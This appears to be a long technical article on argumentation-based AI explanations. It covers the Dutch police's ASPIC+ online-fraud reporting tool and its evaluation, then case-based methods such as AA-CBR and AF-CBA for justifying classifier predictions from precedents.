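Odekerken's team wrote the rules with specialists from the reporting centre and the Dutch Public Prosecution Service. At the top is a rule based on Article 326 of the Dutch Criminal Code, which defines fraud as misleading someone through false contact details, deceptive tricks or an accumulation of lies. Below it are rules that connect legal terms to facts a citizen can be expected to know. A simplified diagram of the system includes three of them:

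- fake tracking code ⇒ deceptive trick
- fake payment ⇒ deceptive trick
- paid, not delivered, deceptive trick ⇒ fraud

Other rules lead from the finding on fraud to one of seven kinds of follow-up, such as accepting the complaint, consulting a human expert, treating it as a civil case or rejecting it completely. Odekerken gives the size of the whole system, where "literal" means a basic statement such as "the buyer paid".

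| Part of the system | Number |
|---|---|
| Literals, not counting their negations | 30 |
| Literals the tool can ask about | 15 |
| Literals that stand for a follow-up | 7 |
| Rules | 43 |
| Potential arguments | 126 |
| Arguments that some consistent set of answers would produce | 124 |

The police use only part of ASPIC+. All the rules are defeasible and have equal rank, and the only attacks are rebuttals. In *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025) explain that leaving out strict rules makes it more feasible for police staff to write and change the rules themselves. With strict rules, the staff would also have to guard against violations of the rationality postulates. The tool uses grounded semantics because a criminal investigation calls for a single, cautious verdict.

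### When the tool can stop asking

An ordinary ASPIC+ program computes what follows from the facts it has, but the reporting tool also has to determine whether those facts are enough. In the PlayStation case there is no argument for fraud yet, because nobody has said whether the buyer paid or whether the seller used a trick. The tool should not advise against reporting at this point, since the next two answers could produce an argument for fraud.

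The tool therefore tests for stability. A literal is stable if no further answers, in any consistent combination, could change its status. Odekerken and colleagues distinguish four statuses:

- Unsatisfiable: there is no argument for the literal.
- Defended: an argument for it is in the grounded extension.
- Out: there are arguments for it, but the grounded extension defeats all of them.
- Blocked: there is an argument for it that is neither accepted nor defeated by an accepted argument.

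They illustrate these definitions with a small set of rules about web shops. A web address similar to a popular shop's suggests a deliberate misspelling, which in turn suggests deception. Unrealistically low prices also suggest deception. Registration with a trustmark company suggests that there is no deception. The table applies the definitions to the literal "deception".

| What is known | Status of "deception" | Could another answer change it? |
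|---|---|---|
| Nothing | unsatisfiable | Yes: very low prices would support it |
| Similar address | defended | Yes: a trustmark would block it |
| Similar address, misspelling, no trustmark | defended | No |
| Similar address, not a misspelling | out | Yes: very low prices would support it |
| Similar address, not a misspelling, normal prices | out | No |
| Similar address, trustmark | blocked | Yes: if the address is not a misspelling, it is out |
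| Similar address, misspelling, trustmark | blocked | No |

When only the similar address is known, the program accepts that there was deception, but one more fact could overturn that conclusion. In the last row, the program can't determine whether there was deception, and no answer to a further question would change that. Acceptance and stability are therefore separate, and the tool must reach a stable result before it gives advice.

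### Choosing the next question

If the advice isn't stable, the tool has to pick a question that could help make it stable. Odekerken and colleagues call an answer relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of additional answers that, together with the facts known so far, would make the literal stable with a given status. A set is minimal if it no longer works when any answer is removed.

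In the PlayStation case, under the three simplified rules, there are four such sets for "fraud":

- The buyer did not pay. There can then be no argument for fraud.
- The seller used neither a fake tracking code nor a fake payment. There can then be no argument for a deceptive trick, and so none for fraud.
- The buyer paid and the tracking code was fake. Fraud is then defended.
- The buyer paid and there was a fake payment. Fraud is again defended.

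Questions about payment, the tracking code and the fake payment are therefore all relevant. The tool asks the relevant question with the highest priority on a fixed list. Suppose it starts with payment. If the buyer did not pay, the tool can stop under these rules without asking the other two questions. If the buyer did pay, it asks about the two tricks. If the answer to both is no, the result is "Not fraud: no deceptive tricks", as shown in Odekerken's diagram.

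The fixed list is less ambitious than the original plan. In *Argumentation-driven information extraction for online crime reports*, Schraagen, Testerink and colleagues (2019) aimed for a system that would learn by itself which questions were effective and easy for users.

According to the register, the tool improves on a simple decision tree because it can identify the legal rules that led to a question and explain why another question is unnecessary. Both abilities come from relevance. A decision tree could present the same questions in the same order, but someone would have to work out every branch in advance, and again whenever a rule changed.

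### Why this is hard, and the shortcut that makes it fast

Each of the 15 facts the tool can ask about may be confirmed, denied or still unknown. That gives 3^15 = 14,348,907 possible states of a complaint. Odekerken's team reduced the number to 5,443,200 by recording conflicts between answers. For example, someone who never ordered a package can't have received a fake proof of delivery. But going through millions of states before each question would still be slow, and each fact added to the tool can triple the number.

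Odekerken and colleagues prove that deciding stability is coNP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in every case. One set of further answers that changes a literal's status is enough to show that the literal is not stable, and a program can check such a set quickly. Proving that a literal is stable requires showing that no such set exists.

Relevance is even harder to decide, because it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above the NP-complete and coNP-complete problems. Checking whether a proposed set of answers would make the outcome stable means solving a stability problem. Even a program that could decide stability instantly might have to search through an exponential number of these sets.

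The tool relies on an approximation that Odekerken, Bex and colleagues describe in *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry* (2022). For each literal and rule, the program keeps four true-or-false marks, each showing whether a particular status is still possible. It starts with the facts a citizen can supply and works upward through the rules, switching off marks as it goes. If only one mark is left for a literal, the program treats that literal as stable. It never lists the combinations of answers, so it runs in polynomial time.

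Any literal the approximation finds stable really is stable, but it may fail to recognise some stable literals. This kind of mistake could lead to an unnecessary question for a citizen, but not to advice based on too little information, which would be the worse error in a crime report.

To measure the speed of the stability check, Odekerken sampled 10,000 consistent sets of answers of each size from 0 to 15 and ran the check ten times on each of the resulting 160,000 theories. It took 1.7 milliseconds on average, and the time did not depend on how many facts were still unknown.

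A similar approximation selects the relevant questions. Odekerken reports that it works well for the fraud rules but did not test its accuracy on other rule sets. Exact methods did not exist when the team built the tool in 2018 and 2019. The 2025 paper by Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues provides exact methods for both problems. They use a general-purpose logic solver and are fast enough on real data for a live website. A team starting today might not need the approximations, at least for a rule set of this size.

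### The advice and its reason

The tool gives its advice once the status of every possible follow-up is stable. The reason for the advice matters most when the advice is not to report, since the citizen came to the site believing they had been defrauded. In one of Odekerken's examples, the citizen reads that this is probably not fraud because they tried to buy from a trusted web shop.

A program could build such reasons from the argument graph, for instance with the definitions by Borg and Bex described earlier. But Odekerken considers it far from trivial to generate short explanations that people with very different reading skills can understand. The team chose a simpler method and computed, starting from no facts, every minimal set of answers that guarantees rejection of the complaint. There were few enough sets for a person to write an explanation for each. When the tool rejects a complaint,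 it looks for a set that the citizen's answers contain and displays its explanation.

These explanations are arguably faithful, because the rules compute the advice and an explanation appears only if the citizen's answers contain enough facts to produce that advice under those rules. A citizen who sees a wrong fact in the explanation knows what to dispute. They can't dispute the rules within the tool, but they can still file the report.

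The explanation may be incomplete, because the tool displays only the first match. For example, someone may have bought from a trusted shop and also not waited long enough for the delivery. If the text mentions only the waiting time, that person may come back a week later and receive the same advice for the other reason. A new rule can also change which sets of answers guarantee a rejection, so whenever a rule is added, someone has to compute the sets again and check that the texts still fit.

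### Why the team dropped machine learning

Before choosing argumentation, the team considered many other techniques, including a classifier that would predict the advice directly from the text of a complaint. According to Odekerken, the results were unsatisfactory for several reasons. The classifier did not account for information missing from the text, and its advice was difficult to explain. It also predicted only the advice, and the police needed the missing information as well.

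The team then briefly tried to learn the follow-up questions from data, but this required complaints with high-quality labels. No such dataset existed because analysts often hadn't had time to ask everything relevant, which was also why the police wanted an intake tool.

Rules don't need training data. Machine learning was also an option for extracting facts, but the team chose regular expressions after testing several methods. According to the register, the tool also uses little energy and hardware compared with a large language model. This is surely true, since the program needs only milliseconds to apply 43 rules, but lower resource use doesn't show which would give better advice.

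### What it costs to write rules by hand

The tool took several years to develop. Finding rules for fraud was relatively straightforward, according to Odekerken. The specialists had more trouble with counterarguments, especially with deciding at which level of the argument to place them.

Another of Odekerken's examples shows why the level matters. John paid for a bike, received a tracking code and has waited three days. The argument that he is a victim of fraud includes the intermediate step that he will probably receive nothing. A postal strike is a reason to think the bike will still come, so it attacks this step. If the rules instead made the strike a reason against fraud in general, it would also attack arguments for fraud that have nothing to do with the post.

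A real case arose when the police extended the rules to attempted fraud, where a buyer sees through the seller in time and doesn't pay. The police accept a report of completed fraud only if the buyer has waited at least five days after the promised delivery date. Odekerken writes that it was hard to decide whether a short wait should also count against a report of attempted fraud. If the counterargument attacks the decision to accept a report, it blocks both kinds of report. If it attacks only the finding of completed fraud, reports of attempts can go through. The logic allows either option, so the specialists have to decide the policy.

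The extension also affects the PlayStation example. Under the three simplified rules, the conversation ends when the user answers "did not pay", but once attempted fraud counts, that answer leads to more questions.

The team made the work easier by building a screen that displays the rules as a diagram and immediately shows what changes when someone adds or removes a fact. They also gave the specialists sets of example facts and asked whether each was fraud, attempted fraud or a case that needed more information. The specialists could then judge cases, as they do every day, without having to predict how attacks would interact.

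A small study from 2026 suggests that police officers aren't the only people who find this difficult. In *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement*, Scheffers asked five researchers in AI and law to write fraud rules in a simplified version of ASPIC+. They had about 75 minutes and were given the text of Article 326 and posts from a Dutch consumer forum. Three worked without a language model, and two used ChatGPT.

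The group without a language model found the attacks unintuitive until they drew them on paper. They also wanted to attach numbers to their reasons, because an offer that is too good to be true, for example, makes fraud more likely but doesn't establish it. The tool offered only rules and rankings. They wavered on whether a statement without support was false or merely unknown. One participant said that as the rules multiplied, it became so vague "that you don't really know what's going on."

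ChatGPT helped the other group start faster and feel less overwhelmed. But the legal article was too general for ChatGPT to produce usable rules from it, and the rules it derived from example cases were too specific to apply to new cases. The group's final list contains only reasons to conclude that fraud occurred, so their system could never produce a counterargument. Neither group interpreted the article entirely correctly.

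The session can't establish how long a trained team would need, because the five participants were not fraud specialists and worked for little more than an hour on a task that Scheffers had made deliberately difficult. It is also weak evidence about what current models could do, since it took place in December 2025 and tested one chatbot with whatever prompts the participants thought of. It does support Odekerken's account of where the effort goes. People can list signs of fraud quite easily, but they struggle to keep track of how the exceptions interact.

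### How well the tool performs

By the time of Odekerken's 2024 thesis, people had used the tool more than 300,000 times. Analysts assess the complaints that citizens submit, and in about 85 percent of cases their decision matches the tool's advice. One reason for disagreement is that the analyst looks at the complaint later and may have new information. For instance, the police may have since investigated the web shop because of earlier complaints and found it fraudulent.

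The analysts reach their decisions largely on their own. Soares, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2024) spent 45 hours observing staff who assess online fraud reports at the Dutch police, and interviewed 12 people. The staff valued software that gave them structured data, but ignored the algorithm's advice when they had to judge a report. The 85 percent is therefore unlikely to be high merely because analysts copy the tool. The finding also suggests that the advice saves analysts little work at that stage.

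The figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. At the launch, roughly 32,000 of the 42,000 yearly reports (76 percent) concerned a crime. If the mix were still the same, and if agreement only meant agreeing on whether there was a crime, a program that told everyone to report would match the analysts 76 percent of the time. The baseline may now be higher, because people who accept the advice not to report are never counted. The figure therefore also misses what might be the most serious kind of error, in which a victim follows the tool's mistaken advice not to report. To find such errors, the police would have to follow up with a sample of people who left without filing.

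In the tool's first years, users gave it an average score of 4.3 out of 5 in a poll that popped up straight after use. Odekerken concludes that users seem quite satisfied. The average covers only those who chose to answer, and it doesn't separate people whom the tool encouraged to report from people whom it turned away. Some users may find a Dutch-language digital form difficult. According to the register, the police had the research organisation TNO examine how easy the tool was to understand and use, and followed its recommendations on language and design.

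### Do the reasons make people trust the advice?

Researchers at Utrecht University, which developed the tool with the police, tested how explanations affect trust. The university's early report, *Increasing trust in the police*, compares procedural explanations, which describe how the algorithm reaches its advice, with justifications, which give the reason in the case at hand. A justification might say, for example, that the shop is on the police's list of trustworthy sellers. Justifications increased trust substantially, while procedural explanations increased it only slightly. The researcher Esther Nieuwenhuizen therefore rewrote all the texts that advise people not to report, so that each gives a specific reason.

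According to the report, 72 percent of real users who were advised not to file a police report before the rewrite filed one anyway. In the experiment, the share was 9.4 percent among participants who saw a justification. The difference should not be attributed to the explanation, because the real users believed they had lost their own money, while the participants had lost nothing. A fair test would compare real users before and after the rewrite, and Utrecht University said at the time that those results were still to come.

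Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues describe the design of two larger experiments in *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021). Participants filed a report of online fraud through a mock version of the tool. They all received the same recommendation, followed by an explanation that depended on their randomly assigned group. They then decided whether to go ahead with the report.

The first experiment had 717 participants and compared procedural explanations, justifications and a combination of both. Explanations greatly increased trust, but the differences between the types were limited. In the second experiment, which had 1,005 participants, telling people what else they could do had a "limited but real effect on trust". The published paper, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024), concludes that an explanation in any form strengthens trust,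 and that in the first experiment it also made people more likely to follow the recommendation. It suggests that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

This differs from the early report, and the difference matters for the police. The minimal sets and handwritten texts are worth the effort if trust comes mostly from specific reasons, but if any explanation will do, a standard paragraph about how the algorithm works would earn about as much trust with almost no effort. The published result deserves more weight because it comes with a known sample and a second experiment, but it is no reason to go back to standard paragraphs. A citizen who learns that the shop is on a trusted list can check that claim or object to it, while a general description of the algorithm gives them nothing to check.

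The effect may not extend to professionals. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system and found that explanations had no effect on their trust. The officers followed recommendations that matched their own judgement. This fits the behaviour of the fraud analysts, who had their own views and ignored the tool.

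None of these experiments shows that people understood the advice. Someone can trust a recommendation because it came with a politely worded explanation, without being able to repeat the reason. The two citizen experiments also couldn't show whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad, because every participant received the same recommendation. If explanations raise trust in good and bad advice equally, they could lead more real victims to give up on reports they should have filed. To test understanding, researchers could ask participants which answer would have changed the advice, or give some of them advice based on a wrong fact and count how many notice.

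## Justifying a classifier's output by arguing from past cases

The police's reporting tool uses rules that people wrote. A bank that has trained a classifier on past loans has no such rules to show an applicant, but it can use the loans themselves. Each loan is a decided case, with an applicant's details and an outcome, so a program can treat the training data as a lawyer treats case law. It defends a prediction by citing a past case with the same outcome, then answers objections to the comparison.

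Supporters of explaining by example think that such explanations are simple, that people are used to reasoning by analogy, and that the training examples are real evidence, as van Woerkom (2024) summarises in *A Fortiori Case Based Reasoning From Theory to Data*. But any two cases differ in some way, so whether a past case justifies the classifier's output depends on which differences matter.

### Cases that attack each other

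Čyras, Satoh and Toni (2016), in *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation*, study a method called AA-CBR, in which the cases themselves are the arguments. A case is a set of features with an outcome, + or −. The user picks one outcome as the default, and the program represents it as a case with no features. Case A attacks case B if three conditions hold:

- Their outcomes differ.
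- A has all of B's features and at least one more.
- No third case with A's outcome lies between them, with more features than B and fewer than A.

The new case has no outcome yet, and it attacks every past case that has a feature the new case lacks. The program computes the grounded extension. If the extension contains the default case, the new case gets the default outcome. Otherwise, it gets the opposite outcome. A past case always has more features than the cases it attacks, and nothing attacks the new case, so attacks never form a cycle and all the standard semantics give the same result.

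In the running example, Bob wants to rent out a spare room for £800 to £900 a month. The room is small, with an en-suite bathroom, in an open-plan flat in a building with a gym. The default outcome, +, is that rooms like this go for that price. Bob has three past cases: a small room that did not go for that price, a small en-suite room that did, and a small room in an open-plan flat that also did. The first case attacks the default, and each of the other two attacks the first. Nothing attacks those two, so they reinstate the default and Bob's price is reasonable.

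The explanation is a dispute tree, which records the moves of a game like those described earlier for grounded semantics. The proponent starts with the default, which is the price Bob wants. The opponent replies with a past case in which a small room went for a different price. The proponent answers with a case in which a small room with an en-suite bathroom went for Bob's price. The open-plan case gives a second tree of the same shape.

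If we add a past case of a small en-suite room in an open-plan flat that did not rent for £800 to £900, it attacks both of the cases that defended Bob's price, so the outcome changes to −. The explanation is then a tree in which the defence of the default cannot answer every attack.

The added case is the closest match to Bob's room, since Bob's room has all its features and no other such case has more. Čyras and colleagues prove that when there is a single closest match, it decides the outcome whatever the default is. A program could therefore show Bob only that case. The tree also shows the exceptions that led to it, but can leave out the closest match itself. If the added room had gone for Bob's price, the two original trees would still be the explanations, and the closest match would appear in neither. A tree can also contain past cases that share no feature with the new one, so the paper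 defines "lean" explanations that omit them.

When AA-CBR itself makes the decision, its trees are faithful explanations. Its main weakness is that it doesn't record whether a feature counts for or against an outcome. Suppose a room with the same three features, but next to a motorway, did go for £800 to £900. Bob's room isn't next to a motorway, so it attacks this case and the outcome stays −. But a motorway is a disadvantage, so if the question were only whether Bob can get at least £800, this case would be his best argument, because someone paid that much for a worse room. It would also reveal a contradiction in the records, since the same kind of room without the motorway had gone for less.

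In AA-CBR, two cases contradict each other only when they have identical features and opposite outcomes. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2021) presents a variant that handles such contradictions, but not ones that depend on which features are good or bad.

### When a precedent forces a decision

In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma (2022) specify which outcome each feature tends to favour. Their method, which later papers call AF-CBA, draws on HYPO and CATO, two earlier programs that modelled how lawyers argue from precedents in US trade secrets law. The method needs the training data and the output for the case in question, but no access to the classifier's inner workings.

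In the simplest version, each feature is a factor that is either present or absent and favours one side. Under the philosopher John Horty's rule, a precedent with outcome s forces the same outcome in a new case if the new case has every factor for s that the precedent had, and no factor against s that the precedent lacked. This is a fortiori reasoning. If a bank approved someone with one missed payment, it should approve an otherwise identical applicant with none.

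The rule can be restated in terms of relevant differences. For a precedent c and a new case f with the same outcome, write pro and con for the factors for and against that outcome. The set of relevant differences is

D(c, f) = (pro(c) \ pro(f)) ∪ (con(f) \ con(c)),

where X \ Y means the members of X that are not in Y. So the set contains the supporting factors that the new case lacks and the opposing factors that it adds. The precedent forces the outcome exactly when D(c, f) is empty. Differences that make the new case stronger don't count.

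Their trade-secrets example has two precedents and a new case, F1, in which a plaintiff accuses a defendant of misusing a secret.

| Factor | Favours | c1 | c2 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant deceived the plaintiff | plaintiff | yes | no | no |
| Defendant bribed an employee | plaintiff | no | yes | yes |
| Plaintiff took security measures | plaintiff | yes | no | yes |
| Information obtainable elsewhere | defendant | yes | yes | no |
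| Product can be reverse-engineered | defendant | no | no | yes |
| Plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders | defendant | yes | yes | yes |
| Winner | | plaintiff | defendant | plaintiff (predicted) |

Neither precedent forces a decision in F1. The plaintiff won c1, but F1 lacks the deception and adds a product that can be reverse-engineered. The defendant won c2, but in F1 the information was not obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff had taken security measures.

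Suppose a classifier predicts that the plaintiff wins F1. A proponent defends this prediction in a game for grounded semantics and must open by citing a best precedent. A precedent is best if it has the predicted outcome and no other precedent with that outcome has a proper subset of its relevant differences from F1. Only c1 qualifies here. The opponent can then distinguish F1 from c1 in two ways or cite c2 as a counterexample.

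| Opponent's objection | Proponent's reply |
|---|---|
| There was no deception in F1 | Bribing an employee is also a dishonest way to get a secret, so it can take the place of deception |
| In F1 the product can be reverse-engineered | This resembles a factor already in c1, that the information was obtainable elsewhere |
| The defendant won c2 | After the two replies above, c1 matches F1, so c2 is not a counterexample to it |

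The first two replies are called downplaying, and each one changes the precedent. Replacing deception with bribery, and "obtainable elsewhere" with "can be reverse-engineered", turns c1 into a case with exactly the factors of F1. A decision for the plaintiff in such a case would force the same outcome in F1. The proponent could also have said that one difference cancels another, for instance that the bribery outweighs the possibility of reverse engineering.

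The resulting defence is conditional: given c1, the plaintiff should win F1 if bribery is as bad as deception and if reverse engineering matters no more than availability elsewhere. A lawyer can see both assumptions and dispute either one. The model contains no reasons for them, which is why Prakken and Ratsma call it "top-level". They suggest that a developer could draw such reasons from a hierarchy of factors or from legal values, such as preferring honesty to economic competition, and write them as structured arguments in ASPIC+.

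Many features are numbers or grades, so the full model uses dimensions, whose values are more or less favourable to a side. In this version, the plaintiff in c1 had disclosed the secret to 20 people and the plaintiff in F1 to 10, which makes F1 stronger for the plaintiff on that point. The opponent lists every point on which the new case is worse than the precedent, and the proponent replies that the new case's advantages make up for them.

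The proponent may also reply that a difference simply doesn't matter, without naming anything that compensates for it. With this move available, the proponent can always win if there is any precedent to cite. The content of the defence depends on the case:

- If a precedent forces the predicted outcome, the opponent cannot distinguish it.
- If no precedent forces either outcome, the replies show what someone must accept to justify the prediction.
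- If precedents force only the opposite outcome, the defence shows that accepting the prediction would contradict the case base.

A user therefore learns nothing from the fact that the proponent won.

### Three datasets

Prakken and Ratsma tested the model on data about mushrooms, telecom customers and applicants to a master's programme. To find the direction of each feature, they measured its correlation with the outcome. They then treated each case in turn as the new case and all the others as possible precedents. A case has a trivial defence if at least one precedent with the same outcome has no relevant differences from it. A case is consistent if no other case with the opposite outcome is at least as favourable to the first case's outcome.

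| | Mushroom | Churn | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | poisonous or edible | customer leaves or stays | admitted or refused |
| Cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| Cases with a trivial defence | 99.83% | 91.52% | 92.00% |
| Average number of best precedents | 82 | 77 | 106 |
| Consistent cases | 98.82% | 48.38% | 79.80% |
| Removals needed to make all cases consistent | 26 | 798 | 16 |

In random samples of 500 cases, the share with a trivial defence was only 77 percent for Mushroom and 62.2 percent for Churn. The share rises with more data because a larger case base is more likely to contain a precedent without relevant differences.

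Under Horty's rule, a trivial defence is the strongest available because it needs no extra assumptions. But the model was meant to show an argument about differences, and on full datasets there are rarely any differences to argue about. A trivial defence is also a useful sign of a correct prediction only if wrong predictions seldom have one.

Prakken and Ratsma checked this with real classifiers, a logistic regression for Churn and a random forest (which combines many decision trees) for Admission.

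| Share with a trivial defence | Churn, 500 cases | Churn, all cases | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 75.55% | 96.88% | 95.09% |
| Incorrect predictions | 59.34% | 93.51% | 68.75% |

On the full Churn data, having a trivial defence barely distinguishes correct predictions from incorrect ones. If the classifier is right 80 percent of the time, learning that a prediction has a trivial defence raises the chance that it is correct to only about 81 percent. On Admission, the absence of a trivial defence is a useful warning. If that classifier is right 95 percent of the time, about a quarter of its predictions without a trivial defence are wrong, compared with one in twenty overall. However, the Admission figure for incorrect predictions is based on few cases, because the classifier makes few mistakes on 500 applicants.

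The Churn result is worse than the inconsistency of the data alone would suggest. If someone reversed the outcome of every Churn case, about 52 percent of these wrong outcomes would have a trivial defence, whereas 93.51 percent of the classifier's own mistakes have one. This is probably because classifiers make mistakes on customers who resemble people with the opposite outcome, and the proponent can cite those people from the training data.

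#### Contradictory precedents

One of the paper's sample explanations concerns an applicant whom the classifier would admit. The university had admitted someone who was no better than the applicant on any of the seven features. But it had also refused someone with higher test scores, better grades, stronger references and no less research experience than the applicant. Under Horty's rule, these precedents require the university both to admit and to refuse the applicant.

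Some contradictions of this kind are unavoidable. Two customers with the same contract can want different things, and the data may omit whatever made the difference. Prakken and Ratsma therefore think that the user should be told when precedents conflict. On Churn, the classifier's weighted F1-score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both kinds of error, was 0.891 on consistent cases and 0.722 on inconsistent ones. Telling users about the conflict would warn them that a prediction is less reliable, although on Churn the warning would apply to more than half the customers.

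#### Which precedent, and which differences

A customer in the Churn data has 77 best precedents on average, so the choice of which one to cite is somewhat arbitrary. The explanation can also be long. A sample explanation from the Mushroom data compares two mushrooms on 21 features, from cap shape to habitat, without singling out the fishy odor they share.

When the defence isn't trivial, its strength depends on the compensation. In an example from Churn, the classifier predicts that a man will stay with the company. He joined three months later than the customer in the precedent and has paid $21 less in total, both of which make staying less likely. But he also shares the membership with a partner, pays $7 less a month, and pays by automatic transfer, and men in these data are more likely to stay. The prediction follows if these features compensate for the two worse ones, but the explanation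 doesn't establish that they do. In these experiments, the proponent could use any better feature to compensate for any worse one. The proponent could defend at least one best precedent by naming such a feature in all but one case across the three sets of 500, but this is only mildly encouraging because the rule for compensation was so permissive.

#### Features that depend on each other

The model also assumes that each feature favours the same outcome regardless of the other features. In Prakken and Ratsma's example, being purple might correlate with being edible across the whole dataset, even though it is a good sign only in large mushrooms. The program would then treat a small purple mushroom as more likely to be edible than a small brown one, and might cite the brown one as a precedent that forces the outcome "edible" for the purple one.

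A single feature can cause the same problem. Both low and high blood pressure can indicate disease, so neither "higher is worse" nor "lower is worse" is correct. Classifiers such as random forests can learn these patterns, which is often why people use them. Prakken and Ratsma accept that their model may be less suitable for explaining such classifiers.

### A defence of the output

Prakken and Ratsma state that their method shows how a different model could justify the classifier's output, not how the classifier reached it. The justification "can fully deviate from the way the prediction model works", and the graph is built without access to the model. Fidelity doesn't help in judging the method, because the proponent can win for any output and the method therefore always agrees with the classifier.

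Prakken and Ratsma use this point to answer an objection based on the work of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. The objection is that an explanation system that classifies worse than the black box may lead people away from correct predictions, while one that classifies just as well makes the black box unnecessary. They reply that their system makes no predictions of its own, so it cannot compete with the classifier. This answers the objection, but it also means that the system never disagrees with the classifier. It can warn users only through the assumptions it lists, and a trivial defence lists none.

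Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2022) warn in *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* that the justification is likely to be a rationalisation unless the directions, compensations and choice of precedents reflect the classifier's real reasons.

### Choosing better precedents

Van Woerkom and colleagues also found a simple way to reduce the number of best precedents. The original definition compares sets of differences, so a precedent that differs from the new case on one feature doesn't rule out one that differs on ten other features. Their definition counts the differences instead, and breaks ties by choosing the precedent with the most identical values. This cuts the average number of best precedents on the same three datasets from about 82, 77 and 106 to 5.6, 2.1 and 2.6. They call their definition somewhat ad hoc, but it makes the choice of precedent less arbitrary.

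The same paper proves that the proponent wins with a precedent exactly when the precedent forces the outcome or when the points on which the new case is better compensate for those on which it is worse. A program can therefore compute the explanation by checking this condition directly, without playing the argument game. The game always has the same few moves, so its value lies in presenting the objections and replies to a person.

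To deal with contradictory data, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, score each precedent's "authoritativeness". For a precedent c, let a be the number of cases that are at least as favourable to c's outcome and had that outcome, including c itself. Let d be the number that are at least as favourable to it but had the opposite outcome. There are two basic scores, where N is the size of the case base:

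- relative score = a / (a + d)
- absolute score = a / N

A precedent with two supporting cases besides itself and one opposing case has a relative score of 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The relative score alone would give the maximum score of 1 to an odd case that resembles no other, so Peters and colleagues prefer the harmonic mean of the two scores, an average that is low if either score is low.

They use the score as a further test for best precedents. On Churn, the number of times a cited precedent led to a contradiction fell from 19,484 to 4. On COMPAS, a dataset about whether convicted people reoffend, it fell from 492,176 to zero. The drawback was that the average number of best precedents on Churn rose from about 34 to 43.

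This makes the justifications tidier, but the contradictions are still in the data. A customer whose precedents support both outcomes may now get a justification that presents only one side, even though the classifier did worst on these customers in the earlier experiments. A developer who uses the score should still report the contradiction. *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* (Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh, 2025) instead starts from a version of Horty's theory that doesn't assume consistent precedents.

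Peters and colleagues also use the classifier's own earlier predictions as precedents when the training data are unavailable, as has happened at the Dutch police for privacy reasons. To test this on the Churn dataset, they trained a classifier on half the data and built the case base from its predictions on the other half. The number of best precedents and the share of trivial defences were close to those obtained with the original labels.

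Precedents of this kind are better evidence of the classifier's behaviour than training labels are, because they show what it has learned to do rather than what it was supposed to learn. But they are worse evidence that a prediction is right, because one mistake can serve as a precedent for the next. Peters and colleagues say users should always be told which kind of precedent they are seeing.

### Letting the proponent lose

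Another weakness of the original model is that it lets any features compensate for any others. In *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge*, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2025) add a second argumentation framework for knowledge about the domain, and use a program that learns rules from data to help experts supply that knowledge. Their follow-up, *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (2026), derives preferences between groups of features from SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a classifier's outputs. One group may compensate for another only if it is more than three times as important. A "global" version applies the same preferences to all cases, and a "conditional" version learns separate preferences for different kinds of cases.

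This gives the justification some connection to a trained model, though SHAP values are estimates. It also means the proponent can lose. The 2026 paper drops the reply that a difference doesn't matter and uses the game as a classifier. The program tries to defend each of the two outcomes. If it can defend only one, it predicts that one. Otherwise, it predicts the more common outcome in the data.

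The table shows average results for the conditional version. The terrorism data record attacks, and the task is to identify suicide attacks.

| | Admission | Churn | Terrorism | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the more common outcome | 92.2% | 73.4% | 94.8% | 65.6% |
| Accuracy of the argument game | 92% | 77% | 95% | 67% |
| Accuracy of a random forest | 92% | 79% | 98% | 66% |
| Cases with exactly one defensible outcome | 86% | 71% | 76% | 14% |
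| Accuracy of the game on those cases | 93% | 82% | 98% | 75% |
| Accuracy of the random forest on those cases | 94% | 82% | 99% | 71% |

The game is an unimpressive classifier. On every dataset except Churn, its accuracy is within two percentage points of the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome. It does better on cases with exactly one defensible outcome, but so does the random forest, so the improvement is partly due to these cases being easier.

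The result is more promising for explaining another classifier's output. A defence of one outcome means more if the program cannot also defend the opposite one. On Churn, this happens in 71 percent of cases, and both the game and the random forest are more accurate on those cases. On COMPAS, the program could defend either outcome for 86 percent of people. Someone predicted to reoffend should know that the same method could have justified the opposite prediction.

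The defences are also short. None went more than three moves deep, although on COMPAS they averaged about 72 branches and had as many as 1,093. Peters and colleagues compare this with decision trees, which had 1,091 end points on Churn and 1,993 on COMPAS. This comparison favours the defences, because explaining one prediction with a decision tree takes only one path through the tree, about 11 steps on average for Churn, while a defence includes every branch. Peters and colleagues call for a user study to find out when people can follow these explanations.

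### The police's web shop checker

When a classifier decides by reasoning from precedents, the argument that justifies its output also largely explains how it reached that output. Odekerken and Bex (2020), in *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop*, describe such a system for the Dutch police, whose analysts check suspicious web shops by hand. The analysts need reasons as well as a verdict, since the police have to inform the public and may ask a registrar to take a site down. Because fraudsters change their methods, Odekerken and Bex also wanted analysts to be able to update the system without waiting for an AI specialist to retrain it.

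The checker downloads a shop's pages and extracts features from them, sometimes by querying outside organisations. ASPIC+ rules then turn the features into factors, which are either "bona fide" (a sign of an honest shop) or "mala fide" (a sign of fraud). For example, a program may find a trustmark company's logo on a site, while the company's records show that the shop isn't registered. Together these findings support the mala fide factor "uses fake hallmark logo". If an analyst looks at the site and finds no logo, they can enter that observation. The rule for the analyst's observation has priority over the rule for the program's, so the argument for the fake logo is no longer in the grounded extension.

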